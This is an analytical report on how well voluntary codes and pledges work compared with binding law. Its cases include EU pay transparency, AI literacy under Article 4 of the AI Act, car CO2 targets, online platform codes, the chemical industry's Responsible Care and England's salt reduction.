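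Most of the other countries were working on their laws. Euractiv's *Règles de transparence salariale* (2026) counted three countries with partial laws in September and thirteen that were preparing bills or had sent them to parliament. By early November, Denmark had proposed that its law take effect in March 2027, and Croatia had opened a public consultation. According to Trusaic, the German ministry has confirmed that reporting and the individual right to information will not apply before June 2028. German employees may therefore not get the full right until more than fourteen years after the recommendation.

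A few governments were openly reluctant. Sweden stopped preparing its law in March and said it would seek to postpone and renegotiate the directive, although in June it told its equality ombudsman to continue preparations. Estonia adopted only some of the rules on recruitment, and its economy minister said the country would rather pay a fine than add to the burden on businesses. In February, Estonia had also opposed making governments responsible for AI literacy, so opposing rules for firms does not mean it wants the state to do their tasks instead.

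The Commission has been slow to put pressure on governments that missed the directive's deadline. On 18 September, more than three months after the deadline, European trade unions called on it to penalise these governments, and it had not yet opened formal proceedings over the directive, according to Teraz.sk's *ETUC chce, aby eurokomisia trestala EÚ za netransparentné odmeňovanie* (2026). In November it publicly criticised the delays in countries such as Germany, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *EU* (2026).

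Governments often miss such deadlines, so the delay is not a sign that they object to pay transparency in particular. A week after the unions' complaint, the Commission began proceedings over several other late directives. The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026) reports that the Commission wrote to 26 governments about gas market rules and to all 27 about industrial pollution. They had two months to reply before it could take the next step.

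Even so, the directive has changed what a reluctant government has to do. Governments could ignore the recommendation without explaining why, but under the directive Sweden had to ask for a postponement and Estonia had to discuss paying a fine. The directive has also pushed most governments to draft detailed rules, whereas many had not adopted even one of four optional measures after the recommendation.

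It is too early to say whether the directive will narrow pay gaps, and the trend alone won be enough to show it. Women in the EU earned 11.1% less per hour than men in 2024, according to *International Equal Pay Day* (EPRS, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. The gap was 12.7% when the EU approved the directive, so it was already shrinking before any country had fully adopted the new rules.

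### From the EU to governments, and from governments to firms

EU recommendations to governments can fail to change what firms do in two ways. Governments may not act on the recommendations, firms may not act on what their government encourages, and these losses multiply. Suppose 1,000 firms do not train their staff in AI, 60% of them are in countries whose governments run a serious campaign, and one in ten of those firms starts training as a result. Then 60 firms change what they do. If every government ran such a campaign, the number would still be only 100.

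| Instrument | From the EU to governments | From governments to firms |
|---|---|---|
| Adult-learning benchmarks | Encouragement | Each government decides |
| 2014 pay recommendation | Encouragement | Binding duties or encouragement, where governments acted |
| 2023 pay directive | Binding duty to legislate | Binding duties |
| Article 4 as the Commission proposed it | Binding duty to encourage | Encouragement |
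| Article 4 as adopted | Binding duty to support firms | EU law binds firms directly |

The Commission's version of Article 4 would have placed a binding duty on governments, unlike the adult-learning benchmarks, but a duty to encourage is hard to enforce. The Commission can easily check whether a government has passed a pay transparency law by 7 June, but even publishing a leaflet can count as encouragement. The Commission would have struggled to prove a breach, and it was slow to act even over the pay directive, where the breach was plain.

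The second link would have relied on firms' goodwill. The German pay audits suggest that a request in a statute may hardly affect what firms do if it carries no money or penalty. Encouragement is somewhat more likely to work for training than for pay audits, because a firm can gain from competent staff, whereas an audit may only reveal problems.

As adopted, Article 4 avoids most of this problem because it is part of a regulation, which applies to firms directly, without national legislation. A bakery in Sweden and one in Slovakia have therefore had the same duty since the same day. Governments still control supervision and fines, though, so a reluctant government can weaken the duty by giving its supervisory authority little money or few powers.

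### Common objectives for AI literacy

The amended Article 4 supplements the duty on firms with common objectives from the AI Board and practical examples from the Commission. These resemble parts of the open method of coordination, under which governments exchanged good practice, but the Commission's examples are meant for firms directly, without going through governments.

The European Commission's repository already held more than 40 examples before the amendment, but such a collection mostly helps people who are looking for ideas. A firm that has never thought about AI training is unlikely to find it. Similarly, Romania's adult-learning figures did not improve just because Denmark's were available.

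Article 4 leaves out the steps of the method that put pressure on governments. It does not require indicators, a timetable, national reports or peer reviews, and the EU cannot use it to send a recommendation to a country that falls behind. The Board could add some of these steps itself, since each member state has a representative on it and the article does not prevent these representatives from comparing results.

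The most useful addition would probably be an indicator of how many people who work with AI have been trained to use it. Nobody yet collects comparable figures on this, and better statistics were among the clearer achievements of the open method. Eurostat already asks firms every year whether they use AI, so it could add a question about training at fairly low cost.

The Board would need to choose a question that firms could not satisfy with very short courses. It could ask what share of people who use AI at work have practised finding errors in their system's output, although fewer firms would be able to answer. The Board should also keep the wording the same every year and in every country, because a change could make the figures jump, as they did in France in 2013.

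Governments can also go further than encouragement. Article 2 of the AI Act, reprinted in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, allows them to keep or introduce laws that better protect workers' rights when employers use AI, and to encourage collective agreements that do so. A government could try to use this provision to give workers a right to paid training on the AI systems they have to use. It is legally unclear whether such a right fits the exception, because the article mentions workers' rights and not the safety of customers or patients. A collective agreement might be easier, as it would bind the employer without a new law and give the union a reason to check that the training took place.

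## Voluntary agreements by car makers and online platforms in the EU

The European Commission has sometimes asked an industry directly for promises instead of working through national governments. Car makers promised in 1998 to cut the carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of their new cars. Large online platforms promised in 2016 to deal with illegal hate speech faster, and in 2018 to act against disinformation. In each case binding law was a real prospect, and the EU eventually passed it. The Commission collected results in the meantime, so we can see how the firms' efforts changed as the law approached.

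### The car makers' promise of 1998

In 1995, the average new car in the EU emitted 186 grams of CO2 per kilometre in the official test. The European car makers' association, ACEA, promised that its members' new cars would average 140 grams by 2008. The Japanese and Korean associations, JAMA and KAMA, promised to reach the same level by 2009. The associations made these promises to avoid threatened EU legislation, according to IEMA's *Carmakers under pressure to speed up CO2 cuts* (2005).

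The promise covered each association's average, so no manufacturer had its own target, and each could hope that its competitors would make the necessary improvements.

| Year | ACEA new-car average (g/km) | JAMA new-car average (g/km) | KAMA new-car average (g/km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 169.2 | 179.6 | 184.2 |
| 2001 | 167.0 | 176.6 | 185.5 |
| 2002 | 164.4 | 173.7 | 183.5 |
| 2003 | 162.5 | 172.0 | 178.7 |
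| 2004 | 160.7 | 169.7 | 167.5 |
| 2005 | 160.0 | 166.2 | 166.6 |
| 2006 | 159.7 | 161.4 | 164.3 |
| 2007 | 157.0 | 159.5 | 161.1 |
| 2008 | 152.3 | 153.7 | 151.5 |
| 2009 | 145.1 | 142.6 | 141.8 |

According to the European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach* (2010), which adjusts its figures for a change in the test, ACEA missed its target by 12 grams. It delivered roughly three quarters of the cut it had promised. JAMA and KAMA missed their targets by less than 3 grams, helped somewhat by the financial crisis, which changed what people bought in 2009.

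European manufacturers' progress slowed after 2000. Their average CO2 emissions fell by about 17 grams per kilometre between 1995 and 2000, but by less than 10 over the next six years, including only 0.3 in 2006. Just Auto's *Cars won't make '08 CO2 goal* quoted an anonymous EU source who expected them to average 145 to 148 grams in 2008, but the actual figure was higher.

Some of the slow progress after 2000 came from buyers switching from petrol to diesel cars, which emitted less CO2. Diesel's share of sales rose from 31% in 2000 to 50% in 2006, according to the European Commission's *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in the EU* (2010). If average emissions from diesel cars and from petrol cars had both stayed at their 2000 levels, the switch alone would have lowered the EU average by about 3 grams, compared with the recorded fall of 11 grams.

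### Binding limits from 2009

In February 2007, the Commission announced that it would legislate, and Regulation 443/2009 followed two years later. It set a limit of 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre for the average new car, phased in between 2012 and 2015. Each manufacturer now had its own target, which was higher for makers of heavier cars, and had to pay for exceeding it.

The binding limit was less ambitious than the voluntary one. Mock (2018), in *The role of standards in reducing CO2 emissions of passenger cars*, a briefing from the International Council on Clean Transportation, calculates that emissions had to fall by 2.1% a year to meet the car makers' voluntary target and by 1.7% a year to meet the regulation. Manufacturers missed the voluntary target but beat the binding one, with average emissions down to 126.6 grams by 2013. Test emissions fell by 3.8% a year once the standards were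 in place, compared with 1.3% a year before.

Kollamthodi (2015), in *Evaluation of Regulations 443/2009 and 510/2011 on the reduction of CO2 emissions*, credited the regulation with more than 65% of the cut in car emissions and the voluntary agreement with 22%. I would not rely on the exact shares, because Kollamthodi named fuel prices and national taxes as other possible causes without giving them a share. Kollamthodi also found that compliance had cost manufacturers about 183 euros per car, compared with 2007 forecasts of 430 to 984 euros. Estimates of a duty's cost may be far too high if they are made before anyone has had to comply.

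Emissions began to fall faster well before the regulation became binding. ACEA's average dropped by 2.7 grams in 2007, 4.7 in 2008 and 7.2 in 2009. A new car takes years to develop and stays on sale for years, so a manufacturer that expects a limit in 2012 has to start early. The first stage of the limit was also lenient. It covered only 65% of each manufacturer's new cars, and the industry on average already met it in 2009.

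But a lot else happened in those three years. Transport & Environment's *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), by an environmental campaign group, attributes the fuel-saving models that appeared in 2008 to the coming regulation, record oil prices and new CO2-based car taxes. Then a recession began, and governments paid people to scrap old cars, which shifted sales towards small, cheap ones. Transport & Environment (2010) estimated that better technology accounted for at least half of the fall in 2009.

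National figures help a little in separating the effect of taxes from that of the EU law. In 2008, the average new car's emissions fell by 14.4 grams in Finland and 9.3 in France, which had both just started to tax new cars according to their CO2 emissions. In Germany they fell by 4.7. Manufacturers faced the same EU law in all three countries, so the law cannot explain the difference.

From 2006, Dutch buyers paid less registration tax on a low-emission car and more on a high-emission one, while Germany had no registration tax and only a small annual charge. According to Mock, test emissions fell by 37% in the Netherlands between 2001 and 2016 and by 30% in Germany. The EU regulation therefore seems to have worked better where another policy gave customers a reason to buy the cars that manufacturers had to sell.

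### The gap between the test and the road

All of these figures come from a laboratory test, and cars emit more on the road. Mock puts the gap at about 9% in 2001 and more than 40% in 2016, and blames manufacturers for exploiting loopholes in the test. New cars' emissions on the road did not fall between 2001 and 2008, but fell by about 1% a year after the EU adopted the standards.

The law still reduced emissions more than the voluntary agreement did, but the difference is much smaller. Mock estimates that the average new car emitted 165 grams on the road, 18% less than the roughly 200 grams it would have emitted without the standards. Mock seems to assume that the gap between test and on-road emissions would have widened just as much if car makers had no law to game. If on-road emissions without the standards had instead stayed at their 2001 level of about 182 grams, as they did until 2008,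 the cut would be about 9%.

Reynaert (2021), in *Abatement strategies and the cost of environmental regulation*, studied car sales from 1998 to 2011 and also found that manufacturers both adopted new technology and gamed the test, but did not shift their sales towards smaller cars. Reynaert concluded that the standard had missed its emission target and had not made society better off overall, whereas Kollamthodi's evaluation found a net benefit. So a binding duty with a bad measure can also produce symbolic compliance, and a voluntary promise would hardly have given firms a reason to game the test on this scale.

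The EU has since changed the test and tightened the limits. According to the European Environment Agency, average emissions fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023, then stayed at 106.7 grams in 2024. The limit that year was equivalent to about 115 grams, so the industry as a whole had no legal reason to go lower. A limit of 93.6 grams took effect in 2025, and the average fell by 10 grams to 96.7, according to provisional figures. Demand played a part, because the share of electric cars slipped in 2024 and then rose, but the timing suggests that manufacturers still cut emissions roughly when and as far as the law requires.

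### Removing illegal hate speech

In May 2016, the Commission agreed a code of conduct on illegal hate speech with Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube. The platforms promised to assess most notices from users within 24 hours and to remove content where necessary (Wahl, 2020, *Commission Satisfaction with Application of Code of Conduct*). Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, LinkedIn and several others joined later.

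Outside organisations from across the EU checked compliance with the code by flagging posts that they considered illegal and recording what the platforms did. They used a common method in each round to make the results comparable (Pingen, 2021, *6th Evaluation of Code of Conduct on Countering Illegal Hate Speech Online*).

| Results published | Notices reviewed within 24 hours | Flagged content removed |
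|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| June 2017 | 51% | 59% |
| January 2018 | 82% | 70% |
| February 2019 | 89% | 72% |
| June 2020 | 90.4% | 71% |
| October 2021 | 81% | 62.5% |
| November 2022 | 64.4% | 63.6% |

The voluntary code may not explain all of the improvement up to 2018, because Germany passed a law in 2017 that threatened large platforms with fines of up to 50 million euros if they failed to deal with illegal posts. A company that hired German moderators and wrote new procedures because of that law would have done better in the EU's monitoring.

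The later decline is harder to attribute to changes in what was reported or which platforms took part. The share of notices that platforms reviewed within a day fell by 26 percentage points in two years, although a platform can review a weak notice as quickly as a strong one. The lower removal rate is less clear evidence of worse moderation, because organisations may flag posts that turn out to be legal, and the share of those can change from round to round. New members don't explain the decline either. The European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022) reports that TikTok, which had joined in 2020, was the only platform to get faster, and that most platforms removed less than the year before. YouTube was the exception, and its improvement kept the average from falling further.

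The Commission proposed the Digital Services Act (DSA) in December 2020, between the last round with good results and the first with bad ones. The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Platforms' effort on hate speech therefore fell as binding law approached, while car makers' effort on emissions rose.

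One possible reason is that a cleaner engine developed in 2008 still helps a car maker meet a limit in 2015, whereas removing a post in 2021 doesn't help a platform comply with a law that applies later. Before 2020, platforms could also hope that good results would prevent a law, but they had much less reason to hope so once the law was proposed. However, the pandemic disrupted moderators' work in the same period and may explain part of the fall in 2021. It is a less convincing explanation for 2022, when reviews slowed even more.

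On 20 January 2025, the Commission brought a revised version of the hate speech code under the DSA, according to its page on the EU code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online. Platforms now promise to review at least two thirds of the monitors' notices within 24 hours, well below their best result of nine tenths in 2020. Comparable removal rates are available only up to 2022, so there is no good way to tell whether the link to the DSA has reversed the decline.

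### The code on disinformation

The first code of practice on disinformation dates from 2018. A much longer version replaced it in 2022, with 44 commitments on matters such as advertising, fact-checking and researchers' access to data. Signatories choose which measures to commit to. By January 2025 the code had 40 signatories, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok, as well as advertising firms, fact-checkers and campaign groups.

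X, formerly Twitter, left the Code of Practice on Disinformation in May 2023. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible, replied that fighting disinformation would be a legal obligation under the DSA from 25 August anyway, according to eucrim's *Signatories and Commission Assess Strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation*. In December 2025, the Commission fined X 120 million euros under the DSA, partly for obstructing researchers' access to data, which the code also covers. But the fine was not for disinformation as such, so it doesn't show that the DSA can replace everything X had promised under the code.

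The other large platforms stayed in the code but committed to less. In January 2025, they submitted new lists of commitments so that the Commission could recognise the code under the DSA. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* compared these lists with the ones from 2022 and found that the average number of measures each service committed to had fallen from about 77 to 53, out of a possible 132.

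| Service | Measures in 2022 | Measures in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Search | 75 | 33 | -56% |
| LinkedIn | 99 | 47 | -53% |
| TikTok | 114 | 72 | -37% |
| YouTube | 77 | 58 | -25% |
| Google Search | 70 | 55 | -21% |
| Facebook | 112 | 96 | -14% |
| WhatsApp | 33 | 30 | -9% |

Signatories made their deepest cuts, 64%, in support for fact-checkers. They cut far less from their promises about how they run and report on the code. Google and Microsoft dropped all their fact-checking measures. Meta kept most of its own but said it would keep reviewing them, and TikTok made some of its fact-checking promises conditional on similar services doing the same. That condition illustrates the problem with collective promises, because one large company's withdrawal can release the others from their commitments.

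Google, Microsoft and TikTok said they dropped the code's measures on political advertising because they ban such advertising, which leaves those measures little to apply to. Excluding that chapter of the code, the average number of measures still fell by 28%, so the bans explain only a small part of the overall drop.

According to the code's website, disinfocode.eu, the text stayed the same apart from technical amendments and small changes to the preamble, so the wording cannot explain the dropped commitments. But signing now brought outside checks. From 1 July 2025, independent auditors would check each year whether the largest platforms kept the commitments they had chosen, and a platform would have one month to respond to the auditors' recommendations. LinkedIn considered its promise to promote media literacy too vague and cited "auditing challenges" when dropping it.

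### Whether the link to the DSA changed conduct

A platform can drop a commitment without changing what it does. LinkedIn withdrew from the fact-checking measures, calling them unnecessary, although its own risk assessment for 2024 described working with external fact-checkers to reduce election risks that it rated as high. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network's *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) complained that some platforms were officially abandoning commitments they had ignored for years. If so, the prospect of an audit brought the platforms' promises closer to their actual conduct without making that conduct much worse.

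The audits may reward platforms for committing to fewer measures. Suppose one platform signs up to 30 measures and keeps them all, while another signs up to 90 and keeps 80. The second platform does far more, but it gets ten criticisms while the first gets a clean report. The DSA partly remedies this by letting the Commission consider a platform's unexplained refusal to join a code when judging whether it has broken the law. Platforms that opt out are supposed to show that their alternatives work at least as well. The remedy depends on the Commission asking for these explanations, and several platforms gave only vague reasons in January 2025.

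The evidence of a change in reporting is better. Platforms have published reports under the code's new status, and Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports* (2026) describes updates on their policies, tools and partnerships. Democracy Reporting International points out that earlier reports were the only source of figures on how many researchers had applied for data and how many had received it. But EU DisinfoLab (2026), a research group that has long been critical of the code, argues that counts of labels and deleted posts measure activity rather than impact. It also noted in July that the code had not come up at the most recent meeting of the national regulators' board.

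The code was still active in late 2026. QuotaClimat, a French group that works on climate information, joined in October at the Commission's invitation, according to Torrente (2026), in *QuotaClimat rejoint le Code de conduite sur la désinformation du DSA*. The group can help monitor the platforms, but its signature doesn't restore any of the measures they dropped.

Meta and TikTok agreed to do more after a crisis that summer. On 30 July, more than 70,000 migrants surged towards Ceuta, a Spanish territory bordering Morocco, after viral videos falsely claimed that the border was open. Nearly 100 people died. Within two weeks, under EU pressure, the two companies agreed to set up an emergency arrangement with fact-checkers and to block or demote problematic posts (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta and TikTok agree to fact-check border content after Ceuta tragedy*). The agreement was voluntary, but both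 companies knew that the Commission could use the DSA against them.

The Ceuta case shows that platforms can move quickly when officials talk to them every day about one specific problem. In February 2025, the Commission and the regulators' board had urged the code's signatories to finish a rapid response system for all national elections and crises, according to Press Club Brussels. If that system had worked well, officials would probably not have needed to negotiate a separate one after people died.

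### Threat, measurement and political support

Outside measurement alone did not make firms keep their promises. The annual figures showed publicly that ACEA was falling behind, and it was also public that platforms were reviewing hate speech more slowly. The measurements had more effect on what governments did next. The car makers had promised to reach a number by a set date, so their failure was plain, and Transport & Environment credits the recognition of that failure with inspiring the binding targets. The disinformation code has no such number, so a platform cannot clearly fail it, and the Commission can't easily cite a failure as grounds for stricter rules.

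The effects of political support and the threat of audits are hard to separate, because both changed in the same month. On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it was ending its fact-checking programme in the United States, and a new American administration hostile to such work took office on 20 January. The Commission published the platforms' reduced lists on 22 January. American politics could explain the companies' deep cuts to fact-checking. But they also made deep cuts to support for researchers, which was less of a political issue in the United States, and LinkedIn's complaint about auditing had nothing to do with free speech.

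Meta cut the number of measures it had signed up to by about 9% for WhatsApp and Messenger, and by 14% to 15% for Facebook and Instagram. Messaging apps fall, in principle, outside the DSA. All four services had the same owner and faced the same politics, so the difference might reflect the audits. But it is only a few percentage points, and Meta had signed up to far fewer measures for the messaging apps in the first place.

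The car figures have a similar weakness. Regulation 443/2009 made the target binding, but it also gave each manufacturer its own target, which the voluntary agreement had not done. A voluntary agreement with individual targets and published results for each company might have done better than ACEA's. Nobody tried one, so the data cannot show how much of the faster progress came from the threat of payments and how much came from judging manufacturers individually instead of by their average.

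## Industry codes and pledges on chemicals and salt

The US chemical industry allows a fairer test of voluntary codes than the European car industry does, because some firms joined the chemical industry's code and others did not, and the same reporting law covered both. Since 1987, plants that handle large amounts of certain toxic chemicals have had to report their annual releases to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA publishes the figures in its Toxics Release Inventory, so researchers can compare members with non-members without relying on reports written for the code.

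### How Responsible Care worked

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so careful companies suffered for the accidents of careless ones. In October 1989, the industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted a code called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

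According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the code contained ten principles and more than 100 management practices. These specified actions but set no targets for results. For example, the code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without setting an amount, so a company could comply by redesigning a production line or by using less paper in its offices.

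Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to check it. A board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled one for failing to follow the code.

### Whether members cut pollution faster

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below the normal level for a plant of its size and type.

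The firms that joined Responsible Care were larger and better known than those that didn't, and dirtier than others in the same line of business. After 1990 they also improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year on King and Lenox's scale. This yearly effect was small compared with the standard deviation of firms' scores, which was 0.8.

These figures adjust for firms' size, sector, public visibility and past emissions, but firms that volunteer can differ in ways that the data don't capture. King and Lenox therefore also compared each firm with itself before and after it joined or left. Members still did no better, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Membership grew only from 130 to 160 firms between 1990 and 1996, so there were few changes to analyze, and the test could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

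The figures for total emissions are less favourable to the code. After 1990, non-members' yearly cuts grew by about 11 percentage points, while members' grew by only about 2. This difference remained significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with its own earlier record, although they had only three years of data from before the code.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with self-selection differently. They looked for factors that make a firm more likely to join but do not directly affect pollution at the plant they are studying. One such factor was the situation at the firm's other plants. For example, if regulators in New Jersey forced Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, following the code would then cost Dow less, and the company would be more likely to join. If it joined, its Louisiana plant would become a member too, although nothing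 in Louisiana had changed. If that plant then polluted less than similar plants outside the code, membership would be a plausible cause.

That method doesn't work for firms with only one plant. For a larger sample that included them, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used two other predictors of joining: whether the firm belonged to the trade association before the code existed, and how many plants in the same line of business took part.

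The published version (2013), which covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase equals roughly four years of progress. An earlier draft with fewer plants found no reduction on average, and some of its models showed increases of 7% to 9% in air pollution per employee. The finding that membership did not reduce pollution is therefore more certain than the size of the increase.

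The method assumes that cleaning up in New Jersey doesn't help Dow clean up in Louisiana. This is a weak point, because companies move engineers and techniques between plants. But such transfers would make members look cleaner than the code had made them, so they cannot explain why members looked dirtier.

King and Lenox suggest that membership can act as insurance. A company accused of negligence after a spill can point out that it followed the industry's code, and campaigners find it harder to tell good firms from bad ones when all of them are members. A firm that joins for protection may then cut its spending on pollution control.

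### Accidents at members' plants

The same two economists found nearly the opposite for safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69.3% reduction. The estimate fell to 0.66 when they matched each member's plant with a similar plant outside the code. Even the lower estimate implied savings of $180 million a year.

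Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also report that the code prevented 5.75 accidents per 100 plants when counting only those related to process safety or breaches of the code. This is larger than their estimate for all accidents, and it is hard to believe in full because the code should not have prevented more accidents of these kinds than accidents overall. Imprecise estimates or differences between the samples might explain the discrepancy. The lower figure seems a safer guide and would still be a worthwhile reduction.

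A chemical company has good reason to prevent explosions, which can kill its workers and stop production for months. It suffers much less of the harm when chemicals it legally releases drift over a neighbouring town. Companies that join an industry code may therefore follow its advice on accidents and ignore the parts that mainly benefit other people.

### What outside certification changed

In 2002, the association announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member. The system started in 2005, and members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a Tuck School of Business article that cites a federal report, King writes that his research with Lenox helped bring about the reform.

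Third-party certification does not seem to have reduced pollution or accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) used data on 821 chemical plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare members' plants with others before and after 2005. It found no statistically detectable average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents.

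The auditors' criteria probably explain much of this. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), an earlier draft of the emissions study, explains that auditors check whether a company has a management system with goals, procedures and reviews. Members must also demonstrate progress, but the standard sets no emissions level, so a plant with modest goals and orderly records could pass.

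The voluntary code also had less to add by 2002, because laws and regulations covered 75% of its original activities, up from 13% in 1988. Non-members had to do most of the same things by law, which would narrow the gap between them and members whatever the auditors did.

Certification has a better record outside Responsible Care. The chemical industry modelled its own system on ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard with voluntary certification. Toffel's *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* found that the standard attracted cleaner companies and that they improved further after adopting it. Firms usually seek ISO 14001 certification because they have good environmental performance to show customers. Responsible Care's members had to get certified or leave their trade association, which gave the weaker ones a reason to do the minimum.

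The American Chemistry Council now reports audits at nearly 1,200 facilities. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants have fallen 6% since 2017. Without a figure for non-members, it is hard to tell whether the code contributed to the fall.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's safety body. The institute twice passed its findings about a plant to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. That makes ignoring the institute much riskier than ignoring a chemical trade association. But the institute's effect is harder to measure, because almost every operator belongs to it and there are few non-members for comparison.

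### The EPA's 33/50 programme

In 1991, the EPA asked companies to cut their releases of 17 highly toxic chemicals. The 33/50 programme was named after its national goals, a 33% reduction by 1992 and a 50% reduction by 1995, measured from 1988. Unlike Responsible Care, it had numerical targets, deadlines and a regulator in charge. The cuts were voluntary, but companies had to report each plant's releases to a federal inventory that anyone could consult.

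Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, report that the roughly 1,300 companies that joined had produced more than 60% of the 1988 emissions. The EPA offered them publicity and certificates, and promised not to penalise companies that refused, dropped out or fell short. The agency announced that releases had halved by 1994, a year ahead of schedule.

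The EPA measured that fall from 1988 but sent the first invitations in 1991, so some of it came before the programme started. *Is there Life after Death?* (Hoang, McGuire and Prakash, 2016) reports that the EPA found participants had cut their releases by 51% and non-participants by 38%. If participants would otherwise have made the same percentage cut as non-participants, about three quarters of their cut would have happened without the programme.

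Researchers disagree about whether the programme caused the rest. Vidovic and Khanna studied 2,034 plants belonging to 197 participating companies and found that making its own commitment did not lead a plant to cut its emissions more. This is good evidence that a plant's own pledge added little, but it does not show that the whole programme failed. If a chief executive's promise led every plant in the company to cut emissions, comparing plants within the company would not reveal it.

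Hoang and colleagues compared plants in the programme with plants outside it. Their data covered about 20,000 plants and extended to 2013, eighteen years after the programme ended. Their main method compared changes in emissions since 1988–1990. They also used the EPA's first 600 invitations to predict which plants took part, to try to remove self-selection.

| Estimated reduction due to the programme | 1991–1995 | 1996–2004 | 2005–2013 |
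|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted chemicals, main method | 25% | 33% | 28% |
| Targeted chemicals, using invitations | 66% | More than 90% | Similar to 1996–2004 |
| Other toxic chemicals, main method | 10% | 26% | 58% |
| Other toxic chemicals, using invitations | 27% | 44% | 94% |

Taken literally, the first row shows an encouraged practice continuing after the encouragement ended. Hoang and colleagues suggest that companies had bought new equipment and trained managers who kept finding savings. Participating and non-participating plants also had similar trends in the three years before the programme, which makes the comparison more credible.

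The other rows are harder to accept. A programme seems unlikely to have cut chemicals it didn't cover by more than half, with the biggest effect ten years after it closed. Participating plants may have been changing their products or shrinking for other reasons.

The estimates based on invitations may also be biased, because sources disagree about how the EPA chose the first 600 companies. Hoang and colleagues write that it chose them by their rank in *Fortune* magazine, not by their emissions. Vidovic and Khanna, citing the EPA, say that these were the companies with the highest releases of the 17 chemicals. If Vidovic and Khanna are right, the invited companies had more to cut, and the method does not remove self-selection. A third method gave much smaller effects but failed a statistical check. The programme may well have reduced emissions somewhat, but the estimates vary too widely to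 support a precise figure.

### The average across voluntary programmes

In *Assessing the Performance of Voluntary Environmental Programs* (2008), a meta-analysis, Darnall and Sides found that participants did not, on average, improve more than non-participants. Results were weakest in programmes where participants monitored themselves.

That average covers programmes with different designs. In their literature review, Hoang and colleagues report lower emissions at firms that joined ISO 14001, but no reductions from joining Climate Wise, a US Department of Energy programme. A meta-analysis also cannot correct for self-selection in the studies it combines. The average is a reason to expect little from a new voluntary code unless its design gives reason to expect more, and the later Responsible Care results suggest that adding an auditor is not enough.

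### England's salt targets

England's government loosened a salt-reduction scheme that was already voluntary, so the case doesn't show what happens when a binding duty is repealed. Too much salt raises blood pressure, and with it the risk of heart disease and stroke. In 2003, the Food Standards Agency, a public body, set out to lower average intake from 9.5 grams a day to 6 by 2010. Much of the salt people eat is already in food when they buy it, so the agency focused on manufacturers. If they all cut salt gradually, customers could keep eating the same products without noticing the change.

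After discussions with the industry, the agency published salt targets for 85 types of food in 2006, according to *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and “Regulatory Scaffolding”*. Companies did not have to meet them, but the agency kept a database of the salt in processed foods, and national surveys measured how much salt people ate by testing urine collected over 24 hours. A bread maker that ignored its target could therefore expect officials to notice. By 2011, the salt in breakfast cereals had fallen by 57% and in sweet biscuits by 25%.

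Millett, Laverty and colleagues (2012), in *Impacts of a National Strategy to Reduce Population Salt Intake in England*, estimated that salt intake fell by 0.175 grams a day each year between 2003 and 2007. This was progress, but reaching 6 grams on time required a fall of 0.5 grams each year. The agency also ran a public education campaign, so manufacturers do not deserve all the credit.

### The Responsibility Deal of 2011

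In 2011, a new coalition government launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal, under which companies chose from a list of pledges on food, alcohol, exercise and health at work. *Comparative institutional analysis for public health* quotes the health secretary, Andrew Lansley, promising "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation". The salt scheme that the deal replaced was also voluntary, so legislation was the wrong comparison for salt. The main change was more freedom for the food industry to set and monitor its own targets.

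Laverty, Kypridemos and colleagues (2019) tested the effect with an interrupted time series, which compares the trend before a policy change with the trend afterwards and treats the difference as the effect of the change.

| | Yearly fall in daily salt intake, 2003–2010 | Yearly fall after the deal began in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.20 g | 0.11 g |
| Women | 0.12 g | 0.07 g |

Progress in reducing salt intake slowed by a little over 40% for both men and women. If the gap stayed the same for seven years, by 2018 men would be eating about 0.6 grams more salt a day than on the old trend, and women about 0.35 grams more.

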